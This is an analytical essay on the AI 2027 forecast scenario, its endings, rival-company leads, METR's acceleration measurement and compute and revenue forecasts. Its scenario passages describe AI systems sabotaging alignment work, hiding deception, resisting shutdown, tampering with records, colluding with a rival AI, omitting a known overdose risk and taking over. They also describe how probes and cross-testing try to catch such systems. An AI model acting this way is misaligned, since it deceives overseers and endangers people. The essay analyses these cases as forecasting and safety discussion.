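Agent-4 is misaligned, and in September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent successor.

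Company leaders are interested in pausing, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". They fear that a pause would give China the lead and, with it, control over the future. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The government then joins company leaders on an oversight committee, which hears the same argument.

The two-month figure persuades the committee only because its members also think that whoever gets superintelligence first will be able to dictate to everyone else, and that China winning is a worse prospect than the chance that Agent-4 is plotting against them. If they were confident that Agent-4 was misaligned, they would have little reason to race, since the winner would be Agent-4 rather than the United States.

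A two-month lead also leaves no margin for safety work, as Aschenbrenner had warned, and the safety team can't promise to finish it in two months.

OpenBrain's reason for not stopping changes as its lead grows. In September, it can't stop because DeepCent is close behind. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps going, DeepCent falls to three months behind by November, and China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees. AI 2027 doesn't specify what lead would have made stopping attractive.

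Alexander's post describes how a small lead affects the country in second place. If superintelligence is as decisive as nuclear weapons would be against a country without them, and China expects the United States to get it three months earlier, China must either give in or do something drastic, such as attack American data centers. The same situation could also push both sides toward a deal. In the scenario, China considers moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips American AI companies use.

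The team thought it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo and no vote, and the length of the lead would matter much less, because OpenBrain would see no reason to slow down.

### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so two members decide which one happens. In the race ending, six vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 persuades people to give it more and more control over the company and the government. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. It recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two systems make a deal. In 2029 they persuade both countries to replace them with a single jointly designed AI, which secretly serves the two old ones and kills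 nearly everyone in 2030.

In AI 2027, a second strong developer doesn't protect anyone. DeepCent is close enough to make OpenBrain hurry, and its AI is capable enough to understand the danger but has more to gain from a bargain with Agent-5 than from warning people. The outcome might have been different if DeepCent had been better at alignment than OpenBrain, but the scenario gives it even less expertise.

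In the slowdown ending, six vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers and catches the copies telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. This slows OpenBrain down, since Safer-1's multiplier is 20 while Agent-4's was 70. By December DeepCent has caught up.

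OpenBrain gets its lead back through a forced merger that gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. Its researchers find a training method that produces an aligned model, and by February 2028 its AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. Every month OpenBrain gains another 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress on DeepCent, as much as the highest estimate of the gap between them in August. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method that looks promising and hopes it works. People stay in control in this ending, although in practice a committee of executives and officials holds that control.

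OpenBrain survives the slowdown because the essential alignment work takes a few months, about as much time as the lead and the merger together provide. The team called this ending more hopeful but did not recommend it as a plan, and said they didn't endorse many of the choices in either branch. If the work had taken two years, the committee's vote might only have changed which country lost control first.

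### Are real companies that far apart?

Some readers objected to the idea of a single leader like OpenBrain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are within reach of one another, and a story that puts the leader's rivals three or more months behind leaves out much of the pressure that makes the race dangerous. Researchers take what they know to new employers, whatever agreements they have signed. They also talk at parties and publish results, and some of them spy. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it, and these critics expect any later leader to lose its lead the same way.

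The team expected gaps to widen because a company with a better AI researcher improves faster. One of them also replied that their war games, in which people play the companies and governments, do not lump the companies together. He had come to think the race was closer than he had realized, which counted against this part of the scenario, but he still thought it was a reasonable guess. He thought OpenAI might have faltered for the moment, but he expected the industry to regress to the mean over a few years, with one company again leading by a couple of months.

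That answer depends on what the mean is. A couple of months is plausible if the years when OpenAI was clearly ahead were typical, but the near-ties of 2026 might be normal for a market with several rich companies. The argument about better AI researchers is stronger, and it doesn't depend on which years were typical.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies in May 2027, and AI 2027 notes that many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Yet the only rival that gains much from leaks is DeepCent, through its spies. It seems odd that secrets could reach a company in China more easily than the employees' own housemates.

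The team could reply that leaked secrets lose value as research speeds up. If AI made research 50 times faster, a secret that took a month to reach a rival would arrive about four years out of date, measured in ordinary algorithmic progress. So leaks should keep the companies close while AI makes research only two or three times faster, but would do much less at 50 times. The closeness of companies in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about leads during a takeoff than about leads in 2026.

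### How the scenario has scored so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for its first year with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of progress for each prediction, then averaged over categories of predictions, and found that overall progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought this a worse guide. By July, with more data, they had revised the overall figure to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August.

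AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The speed-up that AI gives to AI companies' software research matters most for a compounding lead, and it was behind the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

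At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening entirely within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they placed the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. One milestone they track is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

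### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Most of these estimates relied on public benchmarks, surveys and guesswork about what was going on inside the companies. In November 2026 METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, published a measurement from inside one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, including data on unreleased models.

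METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports.

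Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, because Anthropic redacted it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, which AI may speed up more than open-ended research. Still, METR's staff saw the redacted evidence before reaching their conclusions, and METR disclosed that evidence had been redacted and took no payment from Anthropic.

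*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the project. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the chips are fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

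Getting two to three times the algorithmic progress from ten times the labor is similar to what the team wrote about Agent-3, whose enormous workforce gave a multiplier of only 4. A reader could easily mistake an increase in labor for an equal speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra concluded that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

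### The authors' November update

Within days, the AI 2027 team responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and four fifths of that is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7. They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Under the scenario's own rule that algorithms make up half of progress, the lead would be smaller, perhaps one to three months. A 1.7-fold overall speed-up then corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of between 2 and 3.5, and OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 2 in late 2026 and 4 in March 2027. By either estimate, a scenario that had looked too fast since its publication now looked slightly slow on the measure that drives its plot.

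The update surprised its writers. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% under their most aggressive model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They called for a pause or a much slower pace across the industry, partly because they expected China to be able to steal the recipe for such a system, and possibly the weights.

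### Speeding up or pulling away

METR's result is good evidence that a progress multiplier above 1 exists, but it is little evidence on whether one company is leaving the others behind, because METR studied one company. Anthropic at twice its old speed could be starting to pull ahead as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, or it could be one of three companies that have all doubled their speed.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The drop also doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away, because a company that starts behind and catches up will improve faster than the industry as a whole.

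The public rankings fit this better than a breakaway. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025, and Anthropic had then spent a year progressing at twice the old pace while OpenAI stayed at the old one, Anthropic would have finished about a year's ordinary progress ahead, or about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. But the two were roughly level in November. Either OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount, with its own AI or by learning from others, or Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

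Some evidence supports the idea that the best models stay inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing the old rate of progress apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. The steady acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic also described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company would say that about trade secrets, but it suggests Anthropic thinks rivals would gain from knowing how the company works.

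By late 2026 there is some evidence that AI speeds up the research and that companies use models outsiders can't. There is almost no evidence that this widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. That part of the scenario can be checked in July 2027, when OpenBrain's American rivals are only just releasing what it had in January. If real rivals are still matching the leader within days or weeks by then, and the leader turns out to have had nothing much better in-house, AI will have sped up the whole field. A delay of six months would closely match the scenario.

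## Revenue and computing power behind a single leader

An AI company could also pull ahead without any automated researchers. A better model attracts more customers, and their money pays for more computing power, which the company uses to train a still better model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. A company that completes the loop slightly faster than its rivals should gain a growing share of the world's chips.

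The loop works only if customers will pay much more for the best model than for the runner-up, more chips are for sale, and extra chips lead to better models. Investors will also pay for chips now in return for a share of later profits, so a company with small sales and good prospects can keep up with a richer one for years.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

The chip and money figures in *AI 2027* come from a supplement by Romeo Dean, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Dean expected the world's total to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from about 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean expected silicon to be plentiful, but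 supplies to be tighter for the high-speed memory that AI chips need and the machinery that joins the memory to the processor.

The leading company starts with about 5% of the world's stock of compute, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, and ends 2027 with 20% of a stock ten times larger, or 20 million. Its compute grows 40-fold because the stock grows tenfold and the company's share grows fourfold. The extra share comes from everyone outside the main AI companies. Dean expected the share of the world's compute held by users in the rest of the United States to fall from 23% to 11%, and the share held by users in the rest of the world to fall from 18% to 11%.

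Revenue pays for much of the leading company's computing power in Dean's forecast. The company earns $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and spends $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion on compute in the same years. The share of revenue spent on compute falls from over 100% in 2025 to about 71% in 2027. Dean thought the figures for the world's chips were fairly independent of the story in *AI 2027*, but the revenue figures depend on AI improving as fast as it does there.

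The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the leader might reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. It found that the fastest-growing companies had been taking less and less time to get from $1 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI earned $1 billion in 2023, so reaching $100 billion in four years would be a record, but one in line with the trend. FutureSearch also estimated revenue by product, considering which AI agents, from customer-service workers to researchers, would be in most demand and what each could sell for. For example, four million customers paying $2,000 a month would bring in about $100 billion a year.

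Aschenbrenner made a similar projection in 2024, starting from training clusters instead of customers. In *Situational Awareness*, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years, from about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to ten million in 2028 and a hundred million in 2030. Its cost rises from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, then to more than a trillion. It draws a gigawatt of power in 2026, and by 2030 it uses over a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. He expected yearly AI investment worldwide to grow from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

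### How the numbers have held up

Dean's numbers have held up well so far. The figures below for OpenAI's compute and the world's stock come mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The 2.6-fold growth figure is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 2025 revenue figure is from the Financial Times, as cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

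| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, perhaps 12 to 16 million of them running |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25 times a year | About 3 times in 2025, 2.6 times in the latest year measured |
| Leader's share, late 2025 | 9% | OpenAI had 10% to 15% |
| Leader's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI spent $16.3 billion |
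| Leader's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | OpenAI earned $13 billion |
| Leader's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI planned $50 billion |
| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic is on course for about $53 billion |

The 2025 rows were the easier test, since companies had already announced much of that year's spending when Dean wrote. For 2026, Anthropic's sales are the closest match to the leader's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. Even if sales then stopped growing, revenue for the year would be about $53 billion.

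That total makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI because the two companies account for cloud sales differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI has counted only its share of sales made through them. Early in 2026, OpenAI estimated that its accounting method would reduce Anthropic's run rate by about a quarter. OpenAI has an interest in that estimate, but if it is right, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $40 billion, slightly under Dean's figure.

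Anthropic's annualized revenue is climbing from $1 billion to $100 billion faster than FutureSearch projected. It was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and $30 billion three months later. At its pace since July, it would pass $100 billion early in 2027, after a little over two years instead of the projected four. OpenAI was above $40 billion in August, so the two companies together were earning at least $120 billion a year by the end of October, up from the roughly $100 billion Benjamin Todd counted for July.

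Spending has also exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, double his figure for the year. The million-chip cluster he forecast arrived roughly on time. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but SpaceX is not among the three companies with the strongest models.

### A fifth of the world's compute each

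Dean's forecast gives the two or three largest developers 15% to 20% of the world's compute each. In its worked example, at the end of 2027 OpenAI leads with 20%, followed by Google's frontier work with 16% and xAI (now part of SpaceX) with 12%. These differences in compute alone aren't enough to put one company far ahead. The leading company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, so a company with four fifths as much, growing at the same rate, would have what the leader has today in a little over two months.

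Dean explained in a footnote that the supplement follows one company because he expected a lead to compound, partly because revenue buys compute and partly because the company automates its own research. He called this highly uncertain and added that the projections could describe the top one to three companies. So the single leader was Dean's assumption, and the compute figures would fit an industry with three leaders about as well.

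How a company divides its chips matters more than a few percentage points in its share of total compute. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 6% of its compute for research experiments and 28% for serving customers in 2026. By the last quarter of 2027, it uses 35% for experiments and 13% for customers. It then has about 15 million H100-equivalents, of which about 5.3 million run experiments. A rival with 12 million that kept the 2026 split would have only 720,000 running experiments, about a seventh as many. Almost all of that gap comes from the leader's decision to move chips away from customers, which helps only if its AI researchers are good enough to keep the extra chips busy with useful experiments.

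The commercial loop and the research loop therefore conflict. To earn the most money, a company should sell its best model and run it on as many chips as customers will pay for. To gain the most from automated research, it should keep the model to itself and give the chips to its own researchers. The leader in Dean's forecast can do both because the world's stock of computing power grows so fast. Even 13% of the leader's compute in late 2027 is about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 75,000 that served customers in 2024, so it can keep raising revenue with models weaker than its best as long as rivals have nothing better on sale. If a rival only a month behind were willing to sell its best model, the leader's customers could leave, and the leader would lose income just as its research became most expensive.

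OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger part in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This shift toward customers came in a single year of strong demand, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that could replace its researchers.

### More chips, but not better models

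The same release gives estimates, with wide margins, of the compute that five American developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
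| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These are the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Meta uses many of its chips for advertising, and Google uses many for advertising or rents them out. The estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if 16 million were running, or about half if chips took longer to install and only 12 million were. In May, Epoch AI estimated the five developers' share at under half.

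The companies' ranking by compute in this table doesn't match the ranking of their models a year later. Anthropic was third in compute but had the top-ranked model in November 2026, with OpenAI roughly level. Google had about as many chips as OpenAI but was behind both. Meta had nearly as many chips as Anthropic but much weaker results. Compute has changed a lot since these estimates, which matters because companies train each year's models mostly on that year's chips. Anthropic has been buying chips fast, but it probably still spends less on compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026.

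The revenue record is even stronger evidence against the idea that a financial lead sustains itself. At the start of 2025, OpenAI was earning more than five times as much as Anthropic and had nearly twice the compute. If revenue and compute reinforced each other as that idea predicts, the gap should have widened. Instead, by the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Under OpenAI's accounting rules, Anthropic's figure would be about $49 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's. Anthropic had less money but built a coding agent that customers wanted more, and investors gave it the money to serve them.

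Anthropic's current lead could be cited as evidence that the loop is working, though OpenAI's lead looked just as natural in 2024. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their chip stocks grew at the same rates from their estimated levels at the end of 2025, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in the spring of 2027 and have nearly three times as many chips by the end of 2030. But no company has sustained such a difference in growth for five years, and a fast-growing company that starts from behind usually slows down once it has caught up.

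### From a fifth to four fifths

The frontier developers together could still crowd out everyone else. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles after about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and reaches about 84% after five.

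The starting share is close to the real one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million of perhaps 16 million running H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18%. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the two companies' computing power keeps quadrupling each year and the world's total grows only 2.6 times a year, as in the latest measurement, their share is multiplied by 1.54 each year.

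| Years from the start | Share if the world triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | No room left |
| 5 | 84% | |

In the faster case, the two companies would be using every AI chip in the world before the end of the fourth year, which is absurd, so the trend would have to change before then. It's also uncertain whether their computing power is still quadrupling each year. OpenAI's spending is only tripling. A dollar usually buys about 30% more computing power each year, which would make the growth nearly fourfold, but the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the usual gain may have disappeared.

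Even the full illustration ends with two companies. In it, almost no one else can afford to train a frontier model, but the two rivals have comparable numbers of chips unless one falls behind for some other reason.

### Chips, investors and customers

While the leading developers use a fifth of the world's compute, they can grow faster than the chip industry by outbidding other users. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25, because factories would run short of advanced wafers. With better chips, total compute would still grow about 1.7 times a year, but no company could keep quadrupling its compute every year for long. Epoch AI reckoned that continuing to quadruple once companies could no longer gain compute by outbidding others would require investment to more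 than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Aschenbrenner's investment figures of $2 trillion for 2028 and $8 trillion for 2030 assume a doubling every year.

Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, already exceeded supply in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis in which the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Chipmakers are increasing supply in response. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

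A chip shortage would not necessarily help the leading company. A few cloud companies own most of the chips, and Dean expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon each to own about 18% of the world's stock by the end of 2027. These owners have good reason to keep several customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory, and SpaceX has rented part of its Tennessee site to Anthropic.

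The companies' promises to buy compute are now much larger than their sales. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost about $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In the same presentation, OpenAI lowered the amount of cash it expected to burn to $278 billion.

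Investors have so far been willing to fund Anthropic. It raised about $79.4 billion when it went public in November, more than any company before it (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The combined $105 billion covers roughly one year of Anthropic's commitments before 2031, which average about $106 billion a year, so customers or new investors will have to pay for the remaining three-plus years. Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth. Two months earlier, Isabel Juniewicz, also of Epoch AI, had found that by the third quarter of 2026 five big cloud companies were on course to be investing more than their operations brought in, so they would need to borrow or sell shares to keep building at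 that rate. Both may be right, since lenders can keep funding such spending until quite late.

Anthropic's compute commitments through 2030 average more per year than its current revenue, so its sales have to grow by about a third just to cover them, before salaries and other expenses. Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity the company doesn't use. If customers stopped arriving, the feedback loop between revenue and compute would run in reverse, because income would shrink while the compute bill stayed fixed.

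You and Bye gave reasons to expect slower growth. The growth of 2026 may be a one-time jump that began when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but only threefold the next year. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will have changed the economy beyond recognition. You and Bye were unsure which to expect, and thought it depended on whether each new level of ability opens a new market or only increases sales to existing customers.

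A slump in demand would hurt both companies, but it might still leave a single leader. Google can pay for its AI research out of search advertising, and Meta can out of its social networks, while Anthropic and OpenAI would need investors willing to cover the gap. A slump could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers and put Google in front, even if it was selling the third-best model when the slump began.

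## Three American companies a month apart: AI 2027 rewritten with several leaders

By early 2026 several American companies were close to one another in the lead, so a scenario with one clear leader no longer resembled the industry much. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites *AI 2027* with three leading companies. Steven Veld wrote it as a fellow of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

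At the start of 2027 OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind it rather than the several months in *AI 2027*. China's DeepCent is more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, as before. Veld kept the original dates to avoid changing too much at once. He thinks the story would be much the same in 2030 or 2035, provided the takeoff is fast.

In his second large change, the misaligned Agent-4 resists when OpenBrain shuts it down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it does nothing, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. Veld also lists three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion matters more.

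Only one of the five changes concerns the number of companies, and the other four all affect the ending. Easier alignment makes it more likely that an extra company builds a safe model, and a competent government is more likely to notice which company did. An AI that resists and persuades can do more damage. Competition therefore can't account for the whole difference between the two stories.

### A month's lead, and growing

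At the research speeds of *AI 2027*, a one-month lag would equal three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in January and 25 months by August. The lag also grows for both followers over the summer, and in September only OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher.

Elaris loses ground partly because it keeps its models reasoning in text. OpenBrain is the first to use "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of written words. This makes the model more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning. NeuroMorph quickly copies the technique. Elaris tries something similar and finds it harder to catch the model cheating on its tasks. Its main product is a personal assistant known for being reliable, so Elaris sticks with text and tries to make text reasoning more efficient.

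In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes back to readable reasoning only in the slowdown ending, after it has caught Agent-4 lying. With three companies, Elaris can choose readable reasoning early because its customers pay for reliability, but the choice lasts only a few months. By August Elaris is falling behind despite its advantage in compute, and it trains a neuralese model, Elara-3. To avoid the misbehavior it saw before, it relies on NeuroMorph's research in interpretability (reading what goes on inside a model), and Elara-3 turns out mostly aligned.

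### Early release and a fatal accident

In May, executives at the three companies argue about whether to sell their best models. Some want more time to fix problems and would rather use the chips for research. Others answer that the first company to market will get the customers and investors, whose money they need to buy more chips. The second group wins, and by June the companies are selling agents that can automate much of software engineering and other remote work.

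Dean's compute forecast describes this conflict between selling the best model and keeping it for research. Here, a company with a rival one month behind chooses to sell. Competition has a similar effect in *AI 2027*, but later. OpenBrain still has no plans in May to release Agent-2, and it starts selling a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3 in July, after its trailing rivals release their own models. Having three leaders brings the release forward by a month or two.

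A hospital network then has NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 update the software that controls its medication dispensers. To make the code faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the logs that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't report it to the engineers. Training had rewarded it for speed. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for national-security tests. Congress also approves $1.5 billion for research on interpretability and control.

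NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. It still can't tell whether its next model is safe or has only become better at hiding its misbehavior, but it deploys the model internally because OpenBrain's lead is growing.

The US government did move toward testing in 2026, though no such accident prompted it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May officials signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. This makes federal testing of several companies more plausible, but an agreement is much weaker than a law that compels companies to hand over their weights.

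One reader doubted that the accident in the scenario would change much. Four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for a day, the reader argued, and it might take ten thousand to shift policy, probably toward the wrong policy. Veld replied that the public in the story is also alarmed by lost jobs and by using models close to the frontier. He conceded that people might well not care until too late, but added that the most drastic measures in the story come from the White House, which doesn't need Congress to approve them.

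### Rival AIs test each other

As in *AI 2027*, the OpenBrain safety team's memo warning about Agent-4 leaks to the press in October. Elaris and NeuroMorph have been talking privately since the summer about merging to beat OpenBrain to superintelligence, and they go ahead because of the leak. NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes president of Elaris, its shareholders get 40% of the merged company, and Elara-3 becomes the only flagship model. The two companies merge voluntarily because neither expects to catch OpenBrain alone.

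The president then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The Department of Energy runs copies of both models, isolated from the copies at their companies to prevent collusion, and gives each model the other's logs and memory. In a week the two systems run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks, and look for signs of deception inside each other's networks.

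In *AI 2027*, Agent-3, an older and much weaker model from the same company, tests Agent-4. Elara-3 is closer to Agent-4 in ability and comes from another company, which would gain from exposing a problem. Elara-3 is also right, and Veld thinks this matters more the longer the questioning goes on, because false stories contain inconsistencies. The tests are still inconclusive, because Agent-4 is smarter, has already tampered with its own records, and draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done.

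The officials and scientists conclude only that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned". They also conclude that a model with hostile goals could probably protect those goals from any further training, so OpenBrain would have to start again with a new model and a different method. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and lets Elara-3 keep running under strict controls.

An arrangement like this works only if at least one of the models is honest, and the story includes a case where neither is. That same month the Chinese model, Deep-1, gets a chance to study a copy of Agent-4, and the two conspire.

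### A deal between two misaligned systems

Agent-4 had expected trouble and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's staff give the copy to Deep-1 to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it expects to lose to whichever American model beats the others, since the United States has far more compute. The two systems merge their work inside DeepCent, and Deep-1 improves so quickly that the company renames it Deep-2.

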